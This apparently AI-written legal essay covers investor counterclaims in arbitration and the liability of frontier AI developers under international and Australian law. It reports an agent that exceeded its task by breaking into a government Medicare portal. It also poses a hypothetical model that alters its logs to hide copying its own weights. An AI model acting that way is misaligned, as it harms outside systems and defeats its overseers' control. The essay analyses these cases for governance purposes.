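In investment arbitration, a counterclaim is a claim that the respondent state brings against the investor in the same case. Under Article 46 of the ICSID Convention, a tribunal must decide a counterclaim if it arises directly out of the subject matter of the dispute and falls within the parties' consent and ICSID's jurisdiction. To win, the state must then show that the investor broke a duty.

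Whether an investor has consented to counterclaims depends mainly on the treaty's wording. The state makes a standing offer to arbitrate in the treaty, and the investor accepts it by filing a claim. The treaty between Spain and Argentina covers disputes "in connection with investments" and lets "either party" submit them, which is wide enough for a counterclaim. The treaty in *Roussalis v. Romania* covered only disputes about the state's obligations, so in 2011 the tribunal refused to hear Romania's counterclaim. One arbitrator, Michael Reisman, disagreed, pointing out that the refusal would send Romania to its own courts, where an investor who had wanted a neutral forum would become the defendant.

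The counterclaim must also have a link to the main claim. If a state expropriates an investor's hotel, it probably cannot counterclaim over taxes the investor owes on an unrelated farm. Some tribunals have required a legal link as well as a factual one. The tribunals in *Saluka v. Czech Republic* and *Paushok v. Mongolia* declined to hear counterclaims under national law because these were not closely enough connected to the investors' treaty claims. A counterclaim under national law may therefore lack the link, while one under the treaty will usually fail because the treaty contains no duties for investors.

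That leaves general international law as a possible source of the duty, and Argentina tried to use it.

### Urbaser v. Argentina

In early 2000 the Province of Buenos Aires granted a company called AGBA a concession to provide water and sewage services in part of Greater Buenos Aires, where many residents were extremely poor. Two Spanish investors, Urbaser and Bilbao's water consortium, together owned about 47 per cent of AGBA. The concession's first five-year plan called for about $231 million in investment, much of it to connect new districts, but AGBA soon fell behind the plan.

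Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001. Emergency measures in January 2002 converted dollar amounts into pesos at a rate of one to one, although the peso had lost more than two thirds of its value. AGBA tried for years to renegotiate its tariffs, and the province ended the concession in July 2006.

The two shareholders started an ICSID case the following year and eventually claimed about $316 million. Argentina replied that the concession had failed because the shareholders had not put in the money. It counterclaimed for up to $80.9 million, arguing that the missing investment had violated residents' human right to water. The tribunal ruled more than nine years after the request (ICSID, *Award*, 2016). IISD's *Urbaser v. Argentina* calls the ruling the first award to discuss a human rights counterclaim in depth.

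The shareholders said they had consented only to arbitration of their own losses. The arbitrators answered that an investor cannot accept only part of the treaty's offer to arbitrate. They also found the two claims clearly linked, because both concerned the same investment in the same concession and separate proceedings might have reached contradictory results.

The shareholders next argued that only states owe human rights duties. The arbitrators rejected this as a general proposition. One clause of the treaty let investors rely on more favourable rules elsewhere in international law. The arbitrators took this to mean that a company could hold rights under international law, and saw no reason why it could not hold obligations too. They also cited the UN Guiding Principles as evidence that companies operating internationally are no longer "immune from becoming subjects of international law",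 though they conceded that such standards do not bind companies by themselves. Finally, they relied on Article 30 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which nothing in the Declaration gives any "State, group or person" a right to destroy the rights it contains. From this and a similar clause in a UN covenant, they inferred that private parties must not engage in activity aimed at destroying human rights.

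The first reason is sound, but it shows only that companies can have duties, which few lawyers now deny. The inference from Article 30 is much weaker. The article stops people from using one human right to destroy another, and its drafters were thinking of fascist groups that might invoke free speech. It says that the Declaration gives no one a right to do this, which is different from forbidding it. *Counterclaims Based on International Human Rights Obligations of Investors in International Investment* calls the argument for a private duty misled and warns against treating the award as a breakthrough.

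The arbitrators then distinguished duties to abstain from duties to perform. A prohibition on acts that violate human rights can apply directly to private parties. International law places a duty to perform, such as supplying people with water, only on states. A company takes on such a duty through a contract or a similar relationship, in which case the duty comes from national law. On this reasoning, a water company that poisoned a reservoir might break international law, but one that failed to lay pipes to a new district would not. This resembles the line Ruggie's supporters drew between respecting rights and fulfilling them. But Argentina's complaint was about a failure to lay pipes, so the arbitrators did not need to decide whether a duty to abstain bound the company, and their remarks on that question carry less weight.

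Argentina lost because the only duty it could identify came from the concession. The Spanish investors had no duty to supply the residents with water before 2000, and the arbitrators held that signing a contract did not create a parallel duty under international law. Argentina's own conduct also hurt its case. Its regulator had approved AGBA's report for the first year and excused the company for the second, and from 2002 the government had shifted towards public funding of water services. In addition, the plan's investment target was binding only at the end of the five years. Argentina calculated its damages from the money AGBA had failed to invest rather than from the harm to residents, and it never showed that international law would require a company to compensate them.

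The investors gained little from the case either. The arbitrators found that Argentina had treated them unfairly during the renegotiation between 2003 and 2005, but awarded no damages. Argentina had to pay the investors just over $1 million towards the costs of an earlier dispute about jurisdiction.

### Burlington, Perenco and Aven

Ecuador avoided this problem by relying on its own law. The oil companies Burlington and Perenco were partners in two Ecuadorian oil blocks, and each started an ICSID case in 2008 after Ecuador raised its tax on windfall oil profits to 99 per cent. Ecuador later took over the blocks, and it counterclaimed for environmental damage in both cases.

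Burlington formally agreed that the tribunal should decide the counterclaims, so consent was not in dispute. Ecuador had to show environmental harm reasonably related to the companies' risky operations. Burlington then had to prove that there was no harm or that it was limited. In February 2017 the tribunal ordered Burlington to pay for damage to the environment and infrastructure, according to IISD's *Ecuador awarded USD41 million in counterclaim against U.S. oil and gas company* (2017). The law firm Aceris Law puts the award at $41.7 million, including about $39.2 million for the environment.

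The Perenco tribunal appointed its own expert to assess the pollution and reduced the damages to account for what Burlington already owed. IISD's *Substantial damages awarded to Perenco for FET breach and expropriation* (2019) reports that the tribunal awarded $54 million to Ecuador and almost $449 million to Perenco. Ecuador had asked for $2.5 billion, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Perenco v Ecuador*.

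A local court could have applied the same Ecuadorian rules. The advantage of arbitration was that the companies had helped choose the arbitrators, which made it harder for them to complain of bias. But neither award is evidence that international law places environmental duties on companies.

*Aven v. Costa Rica* came closer to raising that question. Seven investors planned a hotel, villas and hundreds of building plots at Esterillos Oeste. Costa Rica stopped the work because of damage to wetlands and forest, and the investors sued under a regional free trade agreement with the United States. *Tribunal finds Costa Rica's measures to protect the environment did not breach* (Khandrimaylo, 2018) reports that they lost and had to pay arbitration costs. Costa Rica counterclaimed for the cost of restoring the site.

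In ICSID's *Final Award* (2018), the arbitrators agreed with the *Urbaser* tribunal that investors can be subjects of international law, and found this particularly convincing for environmental protection, which concerns all states. They wrote that the trade agreement obliged investors to comply with the host state's environmental measures, but a few paragraphs later they wrote that the relevant articles do not "in and of themselves" impose any affirmative obligation on investors. These statements are hard to reconcile. The second fits the text better, because the articles only preserve the state's freedom to regulate.

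The tribunal dismissed the counterclaim mainly because Costa Rica had presented it badly. Costa Rica had referred generally to expert reports without stating the facts precisely or identifying the evidence that the investors had caused all the damage. Its estimate of $500,000 to $1 million rested on one expert's experience. It supplied more detail only in its final brief, when the investors could no longer respond.

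| Case | Source of the alleged duty | Damages to the investor | Damages to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urbaser* (2016) | Human right to water | None | None |
| *Burlington* (2017) | Ecuadorian law | About $380 million | $41.7 million |
| *Aven* (2018) | Trade agreement, custom and Costa Rican law | None | None |
| *Perenco* (2019) | Ecuadorian law | About $449 million, later cut to $412 million | $54 million |

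### Treaties that place duties on investors

States could make counterclaims much easier by writing duties for investors into the treaties. The 1981 investment agreement of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which is still in force, requires investors to obey the host state's laws and refrain from acts that may harm the public interest. In *Al-Warraq v. Indonesia* (2014), a tribunal held that this clause binds investors and allows counterclaims, although it dismissed Indonesia's counterclaim on the merits. The duty is broad but adds little to national law.

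The treaty that Morocco and Nigeria signed in December 2016 is more ambitious. It requires investors to uphold human rights in the host state, follow core labour standards, assess the environmental and social impact of their projects, and refrain from bribery. It also allows civil suits against them in their home state if their decisions cause significant damage, injury or death in the host state. The text places these duties directly on corporations, but the treaty appears never to have entered into force, so they are not binding.

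The Dutch government's model treaty of 2019 is milder. It requires investors to obey the host state's laws, including those on human rights and the environment, but treats the Guiding Principles as something investors should adopt voluntarily. Under its most original clause, a tribunal fixing an investor's compensation is expected to take into account any failure to honour commitments under the Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines. For example, an investor with a $100 million claim might receive $80 million because it had ignored abuses by its security guards. Soft law would then reduce the award without the state having to bring a counterclaim. However, the model is only a starting point for negotiations, and it binds no investor until the Netherlands and another state bring a treaty based on it into force.

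The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), a trade agreement among most African states, has the most detailed list of investor duties. African leaders adopted its investment protocol in February 2023. The text in AfCFTA (2023), labelled a draft, devotes a chapter to these duties. Investors must not use child or forced labour or be complicit in human rights abuses. They must carry out environmental impact assessments, restore sites they damage, price dealings with their affiliates at market rates, and stay out of the host state's politics, including by not financing parties.

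The protocol's ban on bribery would bind investors directly, like the invented article that begins "No company shall". Investors "shall not offer, promise or give" an official an undue advantage. A breach of the ban counts as a breach of the host state's investment law. The protocol separately requires states to ensure that investors comply with national and international law, so it combines direct and indirect duties.

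Other provisions are weaker. Investors need only "endeavour" to contribute to sustainable development. They must respect Indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent, but need not reach an agreement with them in a state that does not recognise them as Indigenous. The requirement to meet "high standards of business ethics" is about as vague as the vaguest provisions in the UN Norms.

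The protocol would also let injured people sue an investor in its home state for "acts, decisions or omissions", which might help the woman burned by acid after a parent company refused to replace its subsidiary's tank. But the protocol refers to omissions "made in the Host State", and the parent could argue that it decided this at headquarters. Such suits would also have to follow the home state's law.

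None of this is in force. The protocol takes effect 30 days after the twenty-second ratification, according to tralac's *AfCFTA Protocol on Investment*. Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the trade area was still looking to Ghana and Kenya to help secure the first ratifications of its key second-phase protocols.

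Although the protocol is not yet in force, member states began checking their investment laws against it in early 2026, according to IISD's *African States Launch Regulatory Audits to Implement AfCFTA Investment Protocol* (2026). The AfCFTA Secretariat (2026) sent a mission to Nairobi that February to help Kenya do so. Once in force, the protocol would end investment treaties between its members within five years, including the one between Morocco and Nigeria if both joined.

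It would not cover every foreign company in Africa, because its dispute clause applies only to investors from states that have joined. A European mining group that invested directly from Europe would fall outside it. The main text also omits the procedure for disputes, which states were to negotiate in an annex within a year of adoption. Whether a host state could bring a claim or counterclaim would depend on that annex. Melly (2026) urges governments to ratify quickly in *Africa Must Operationalise its Investment Protection Framework to Unlock Mega Project Potential*, but mainly because he thinks uniform protection would attract investors. Governments with that aim may be reluctant to enforce the investors' duties strictly.

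### What limits counterclaims

A company that never starts arbitration will rarely face a counterclaim. The *Urbaser* treaty allowed the state to begin a case, but a treaty contains only the states' consent to arbitration, and investors normally consent by suing. A company that has polluted a river and made a good profit has no reason to sue. Even a company with a strong claim can weigh what it hopes to win against what it might have to pay, and choose to settle or leave.

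Most investment treaties impose no duties on investors, which limits the remaining cases. According to *試析投資人與地主國爭端解決機制下環保反訴主張之準據法問題* (鍾, 2021), a Taiwanese study of *Aven*, delegates at the UN's trade law commission discussed this in October 2020 as the reason counterclaims so rarely succeed. New treaties would help only gradually, because each binds only the states that join it and investors from those states.

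States can sometimes use an investor's misconduct as a defence instead. In *Phoenix v. Czech Republic*, the tribunal wrote that nobody would suggest protecting an investment made in pursuit of torture, genocide or slavery. The investor does not have to consent to this defence, because the state is asking only for the claim to fail. But the defence gives nothing to the people who were harmed, and a successful counterclaim may not help them either, because the damages go to the state. Villagers near Ecuador's oil blocks, for example, could not ask the arbitrators for compensation because they were not parties to the cases.

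The process is also slow and expensive. *Perenco v Ecuador* took 11 years and cost more than $89 million (Páez-Salgado and Zuleta 2019). That figure covers the whole case, including the company's claims, but it is well above the $54 million Ecuador won. A poor country with a modest pollution claim could not sensibly spend close to that much on a counterclaim alone.

Collecting the money is easier, at least in principle, than it was for the Lebanon tribunal. Article 54 of the ICSID Convention requires every member state to enforce an award's financial obligations as if they came from a final judgment of its own courts. Perenco relied on the article in its *Petition to Enforce Arbitral Award* (2019), filed in Washington, and a state could use it against an investor. But the company named in an award is often a subsidiary set up for one project, and the parent does not automatically owe the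 subsidiary's debts. Perenco Ecuador Limited gave an address in the Bahamas and no longer had an oil business in Ecuador.

Ecuador had a simpler option because it owed the company much more than the company owed it. It asked the American court to subtract its counterclaim award from its own debt, according to the filings listed by Lexis Legal News. A state can do this only if it has lost the main claim. Otherwise, it has no debt to subtract from and must find the company's assets, in whichever country they are held.

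## How existing international rules apply to frontier AI developers

International law places almost no duties specifically on frontier AI developers, beyond those it places on all companies. The prohibitions on a few grave crimes may bind them, and the UN expects them to follow the non-binding Guiding Principles. The Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI, but it places duties on states. These rules had a practical test in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government website.

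### The Guiding Principles applied to AI

The Guiding Principles cover all companies, including AI developers. In 2019 the UN human rights office started its B-Tech project to work out how they apply to technology companies. The project's guidance covers harm that customers do with a company's product, which the EU's due diligence directive mostly leaves out. In 2023 B-Tech published a list of the risks of generative AI, grouped by the human right they threaten, such as privacy, free expression or the right to work.

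Suppose a police force uses a developer's model to draw up lists of peaceful protesters to arrest. If the developer sold the police ordinary access and didn't know about this use, the abuse is directly linked to its product. The developer should use its leverage, which is considerable because it can close the account. If it had adapted the model for the police while knowing about the arrests, it would probably have contributed to the abuse and should help to compensate the protesters. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers, gives up most of this leverage, so it has to do its due diligence mainly before release.

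The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, five experts who promote the Guiding Principles, reported on AI in 2025. It concentrated on governments and businesses that buy and use AI systems, and said less about the companies that train them. A March 2024 UN General Assembly resolution, also soft law, called on states and "other stakeholders" to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

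The Guiding Principles work less well for catastrophic risks. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would threaten the right to life on a huge scale, and under the principles, companies should deal with the most severe harms first. But companies should also consult the people who might be affected, which is little help when everyone might be. The principles don't specify how much testing is enough or when a model is too dangerous to release.

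### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. Countries that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, that their risks are assessed, and that people whose rights they violate have a remedy.

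During the negotiations, the United States wanted the convention to cover mainly the public sector, while the EU wanted it to cover companies as well. Article 3 is the compromise. Each state must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time.

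Two members could therefore treat the same developer very differently. One might require an independent assessment before a model's release and let injured people complain to a regulator. The other might rely on its existing consumer law and voluntary guidance, and argue that these measures were appropriate. The second state must still address the risks and keep its other human rights obligations, but the convention has no court to decide whether it has done enough. Members report to a conference of the parties, much as governments report on bribery to the OECD.

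Article 3 also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption makes sense for a model on an isolated computer but is harder to defend for an agent that developers test on the open internet, where its mistakes can affect outsiders.

The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It opened for signature in September 2024. Over the next year, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU were among those that signed, but no signatory ratified it.

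### What developers have promised

Microsoft, Google and Meta have human rights policies that commit them to the Guiding Principles. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", but does not mention human rights. The first principles Anthropic published for its Claude models, in 2023, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but they were meant to shape the models' answers rather than to commit the company itself to any conduct.

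In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made separate voluntary commitments on severe risks. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable. These commitments are more relevant to catastrophic harm than the human rights policies are, but each company sets its own limits.

Companies can also withdraw a promise. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. In February 2025, Google dropped the list and kept a general reference to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

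A company's public promise can have some legal force until the company withdraws it. In 2002 California's highest court allowed a lawsuit to proceed that accused Nike of making false public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. An AI developer that misdescribed its safety testing could face a similar claim. But the claim would concern the false statement, so a company could avoid it by promising less.

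Outside assessments have mostly examined safety rather than human rights. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group worried about extreme risks from AI, graded seven developers in July 2025 and gave none higher than a C+.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which relies on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first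 known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. Four weeks later, the company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

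OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that it should have responded better. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local task force. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Albanese later described the direct effects as minor.

### What each route would offer Australia

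Australia could complain to OpenAI's home state, the United States. Under customary international law, a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities under its control from seriously harming other states. This duty developed largely from disputes over pollution, such as one over fumes that drifted into the United States from a Canadian smelter in the 1920s and 1930s. Governments disagree about whether a similar duty covers harm through computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but described this as a voluntary norm.

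Even if the duty is binding, this breach is a poor case for invoking it. The damage was slight, and there is no sign that American officials knew about the agent at the time. Australia could argue that the United States should have regulated such testing in advance, and each new incident strengthens that argument by making the next one easier to foresee. But the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Australia would probably need American consent to bring the dispute there. A win would also bind only the American government, not OpenAI.

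The Guiding Principles apply to OpenAI and don't require proof that anyone intended harm. OpenAI should have assessed the risk of connecting an agent with reduced safeguards to the internet, monitored the agent and told the affected agency promptly. But the breach may not have infringed anyone's human rights, since the portal mostly held aggregate statistics. If the agent's earlier attempt to get medical data had exposed patients' records, their right to privacy would clearly have been at stake, and they could have complained to Australia's National Contact Point under the OECD Guidelines.

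Criminal complicity doesn't fit the breach, because OpenAI was running its own software, not helping someone else commit a crime. Breaking into a statistics portal also falls far short of a war crime or a crime against humanity. Combining employees' knowledge, as the Malabo Protocol would allow, probably wouldn't establish liability either, since nobody at OpenAI appears to have known of the breach until August.

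Australian law is more promising because it makes unauthorised access to restricted data a federal offence. The accused must have intended to cause the access and known that it was unauthorised. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot have intent or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had both. Hattie thinks this would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

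The Australian Criminal Code treats the acts of a company's employees, officers and agents as the company's own, but an "agent" is someone with authority to act for the company, not a piece of software. A prosecutor could argue instead that the employees who started the test caused the break-in. The offence also requires intent, which the prosecutor might try to show using the code's unusual rule that a company can be at fault if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants OpenAI prosecuted and calls its security "woeful", but poor security is evidence of carelessness rather than intent.

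A negligence claim would require damage but not intent. Services Australia could perhaps claim the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, which would have little financial effect on a company of OpenAI's size.

In November 2026 the Australian government announced plans to change the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

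The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* had recommended many of these changes. It found that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. Ministers accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

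Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. Since September 2024, a company there has been liable if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI offence would be much easier to enforce if the developer had to justify its precautions. If prosecutors instead had to prove that the precautions were unreasonable, they would need technical evidence held mostly by the developer. Either way, a new offence would not normally apply to what happened in June.

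The draft UN treaty would have added little here even if both countries had joined it, because it is meant for people whose human rights a company has harmed, and the main victim was a government agency. If the agent had published patients' records, the patients could have sued OpenAI in Australia, where the harm occurred, or in the United States, where the company is based. The outcome would depend on each country's system of liability, though the Chair's 2025 redraft would strengthen their case by expressly covering omissions.

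### Knowing help and careless harm

Corporate prosecutions for international crimes have mostly concerned businesses that allegedly knew they were helping armed groups or governments commit atrocities. In the Medicare case, the company's own system did the damage, apparently without any employee wanting or expecting it. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* says the law would be clear if a person had done this, but nobody can yet say who is liable for an autonomous agent's actions.

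International criminal law punishes some failures to prevent harm. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by his troops if he should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to stop them. A manager responsible for thousands of AI agents is in a somewhat similar position, but the rule applies only when subordinates have committed crimes, and software can't commit crimes. The test is also harder to meet for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

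Developers can fairly argue that they should not be criminally liable for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The Australian review accepted that even the companies developing advanced AI do not yet know the full extent of its risks. But the argument weakens with each incident. By late September 2026, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties of harmful activity by its models, so it could hardly call a similar break-in by a poorly supervised agent unforeseeable. Foreseeability would help to prove negligence or perhaps recklessness, but not the intent that the Australian offence requires.

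The older law fits much better when a developer sells AI for repression. If a developer trained a model to find dissidents for a government it knew was torturing them, its conduct would be similar to what the Falun Gong plaintiffs accused Cisco of. In 2021, French investigating judges charged the company Amesys with complicity in torture for selling an internet monitoring system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. The charge doesn't establish guilt, but it shows that software suppliers can be accused of complicity just as chemical suppliers can.

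A general-purpose model is a harder case because the developer sells the same product to millions of customers and may not know what most of them do with it. Selling a subscription to a police force would not normally make the developer an accomplice to torture. The developer could become one if its staff kept the account open after learning that the force was using the model to choose torture victims. Frans van Anraat could not track his chemicals after shipping them to Iraq, but a company that runs its model on its own servers can keep records of how customers use it. Those records could provide the evidence of knowledge that prosecutors struggled to find in older cases.

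Rules that make liability depend on knowledge could also discourage developers from monitoring their customers, because a developer that monitors closely takes a greater legal risk than one that keeps no records. Some courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they usually require proof that the company already suspected something. A duty to take reasonable precautions would remove most of this incentive, because a developer could then be liable for failing to monitor a dangerous use.

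## Whether a treaty could bind frontier AI developers directly

Outside the European Union, no international rule requires a frontier AI developer to warn foreign governments when it loses control of a model. States could create such a duty by treaty in three ways. A legislation treaty would bind developers indirectly, by obliging each state to pass a law making its developers report. A court treaty would place the duty directly on developers and leave national courts to enforce it. An agency treaty would also bind developers directly, but an international body would receive the reports and punish failures to report.

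### What New York will require

A reporting duty already in New York law can be used to compare the three. From 1 January 2027, the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Most of the incidents on the Act's list involve serious harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the Act reserves that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must report that even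 if nobody has been hurt.

OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Medicare break-in under this law, because it injured nobody and did little damage. The AI Incident Database uses a wider definition that also counts events in which an AI system very nearly caused harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Treaty negotiators would have to choose between a narrow and a wide definition, and their choice would probably matter more than whether the reporting deadline was three days or five.

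The 72 hours begin when the developer decides that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If a developer with annual revenue above $500 million fails to report, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first penalty would therefore be less than 0.2 per cent of the developer's annual revenue. Smaller developers must report too, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

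A developer might have its headquarters in one country and run its newest, unreleased model in a data centre in another. If an engineer finds at nine on Monday morning that the model has altered its activity logs to hide that it was copying its own weights to an outside server, the report is due by nine on Thursday.

| | Legislation treaty | Court treaty | Agency treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | States | States | States |
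| Who owes the duty to report | The developer, once its state legislates | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives the report | National regulator | Authority named in the treaty, probably a national one | International agency |
| Who investigates | National regulator | National regulator | The agency's inspectors |
| Penalty | Fine under national law | Fine or damages ordered by a national court | Fine or loss of licence imposed by the agency |
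| If the home state stays out | Members can regulate developers that do business with them | Members' courts can act against assets within reach | The agency can't inspect there, but members can close their markets |

### If states must legislate

Under a legislation treaty, the developer reports to its home regulator by Thursday if the home state has passed the law it promised. The country with the data centre may require a second report. Neither report would necessarily reach anyone else. New York's office, for example, "may" pass reports to other government bodies but does not have to, so the treaty would need a separate clause obliging governments to warn one another.

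The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify other states, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident may affect them. It imposes no duty on the company that runs the reactor, because the state is expected to use its domestic law to get the information from the company.

A treaty that relies on national law to bind companies is weak if a state ratifies it and then delays passing that law. The Chemical Weapons Convention bound the American government from April 1997, but its rules did not apply to American companies until Congress passed an Act in October 1998. The Act also lets the president refuse an international inspection on national security grounds. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI company could use a similar power.

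If the developer's home state never joins, member states can still regulate developers that do business with them. New York's law does this by covering models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, wherever the company is based. But it would not cover the unreleased model in the example if that model ran entirely elsewhere. Member states would do better to attach the duty to the developer, so that a company selling any model in their markets had to report incidents involving all of its models. The company could not then avoid the duty by moving its headquarters unless it also gave up those customers.

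### If national courts enforce the treaty

The central article of a court treaty might read: "A frontier AI developer shall report every critical safety incident within 72 hours" (invented wording). A developer that missed this deadline would be in breach even if its home state had passed no law. The treaty would also have to name someone to receive the report where a state had no regulator.

Many courts could not apply the article without national legislation, which a court treaty was meant to make unnecessary. British courts, for example, would have to wait for an Act of Parliament. In the United States, a treaty can operate as law without further legislation, but it needs the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. After *Cisco*, American judges are also unlikely to infer a right to sue that the treaty does not state, so the text would have to specify who could sue and for what.

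Courts could also read the same words differently. One might count the deadline from Monday, when the engineer read the logs, and another from Wednesday, when the head of security confirmed them. No higher court would settle the disagreement unless the treaty created one.

If the home state is not a member, a court elsewhere could hear the case when the developer does business there. That court could seize only assets within its reach, and it might struggle to obtain evidence. For instance, China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China unless Chinese authorities approve. A developer that moved to a non-member state with a similar law would be much harder to sue over an incident if the only evidence were on its own servers.

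### If an international agency enforces the treaty

Under an agency treaty, the developer would report directly to an international body, which could inspect it and fine it. The European Union has something close to this. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, which has developers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The report must cover the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause, and the developer must keep the documents for five years. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An agency outside the EU would have no parliament to write its rules and no established court to review its decisions.

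Deep-sea mining provides a precedent from a treaty with more members. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company may mine the ocean floor beyond national waters only if a member state sponsors it and it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The Authority can suspend the contract or fine the company, and a special chamber hears disputes between them. An AI treaty could similarly require developers to get a licence from the agency for the largest training runs. The licence could contain the 72-hour duty, a right of inspection and the developer's consent to arbitration.

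The same precedent shows that a company may turn to an important state that stays out of the treaty. The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose other subsidiaries held contracts with the Authority, applied to the American government for permission to mine in the international area. An AI developer could turn to a non-member more easily, because its data centres would stand on that state's own territory. The agency's members could respond by refusing to buy the company's services or sell it chips, but they would have to be willing to give up those services and sales.

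### Whom the published proposals address

The Council of Europe's convention, the only binding treaty on AI, does little to bind frontier developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention acquired no obligation directed at general-purpose models. Researchers and campaigners have proposed much stricter treaties, but these too mostly address states.

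*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is among the strictest proposed AI treaties. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each member state would promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations and not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so. The state would have to report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international agency in advance and hand over the training code. The agency could order a pause, interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

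The agency would thus have great power over companies, but they would owe it no duties of their own. The treaty leaves punishment to national authorities. The draft's commentary says its writers are not well versed in international law, and they rely heavily on arms control treaties, which bind states. For private companies, they point to the American laws that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Addressing states also has practical advantages. A government controls the territory, the electricity supply and the police, and a ban on "any entity" also covers universities and hobbyists. A duty only on companies would leave out a government's own AI programme, which could be just as dangerous.

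One footnote comes closer to a direct duty by suggesting that states might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence. If they did this through the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court could try the researcher but not the employer.

Other proposals also make states the parties. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, borrow from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and address their provisions to "States Parties". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with sanctions and visa bans against those who resist. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries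 and China sign, and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

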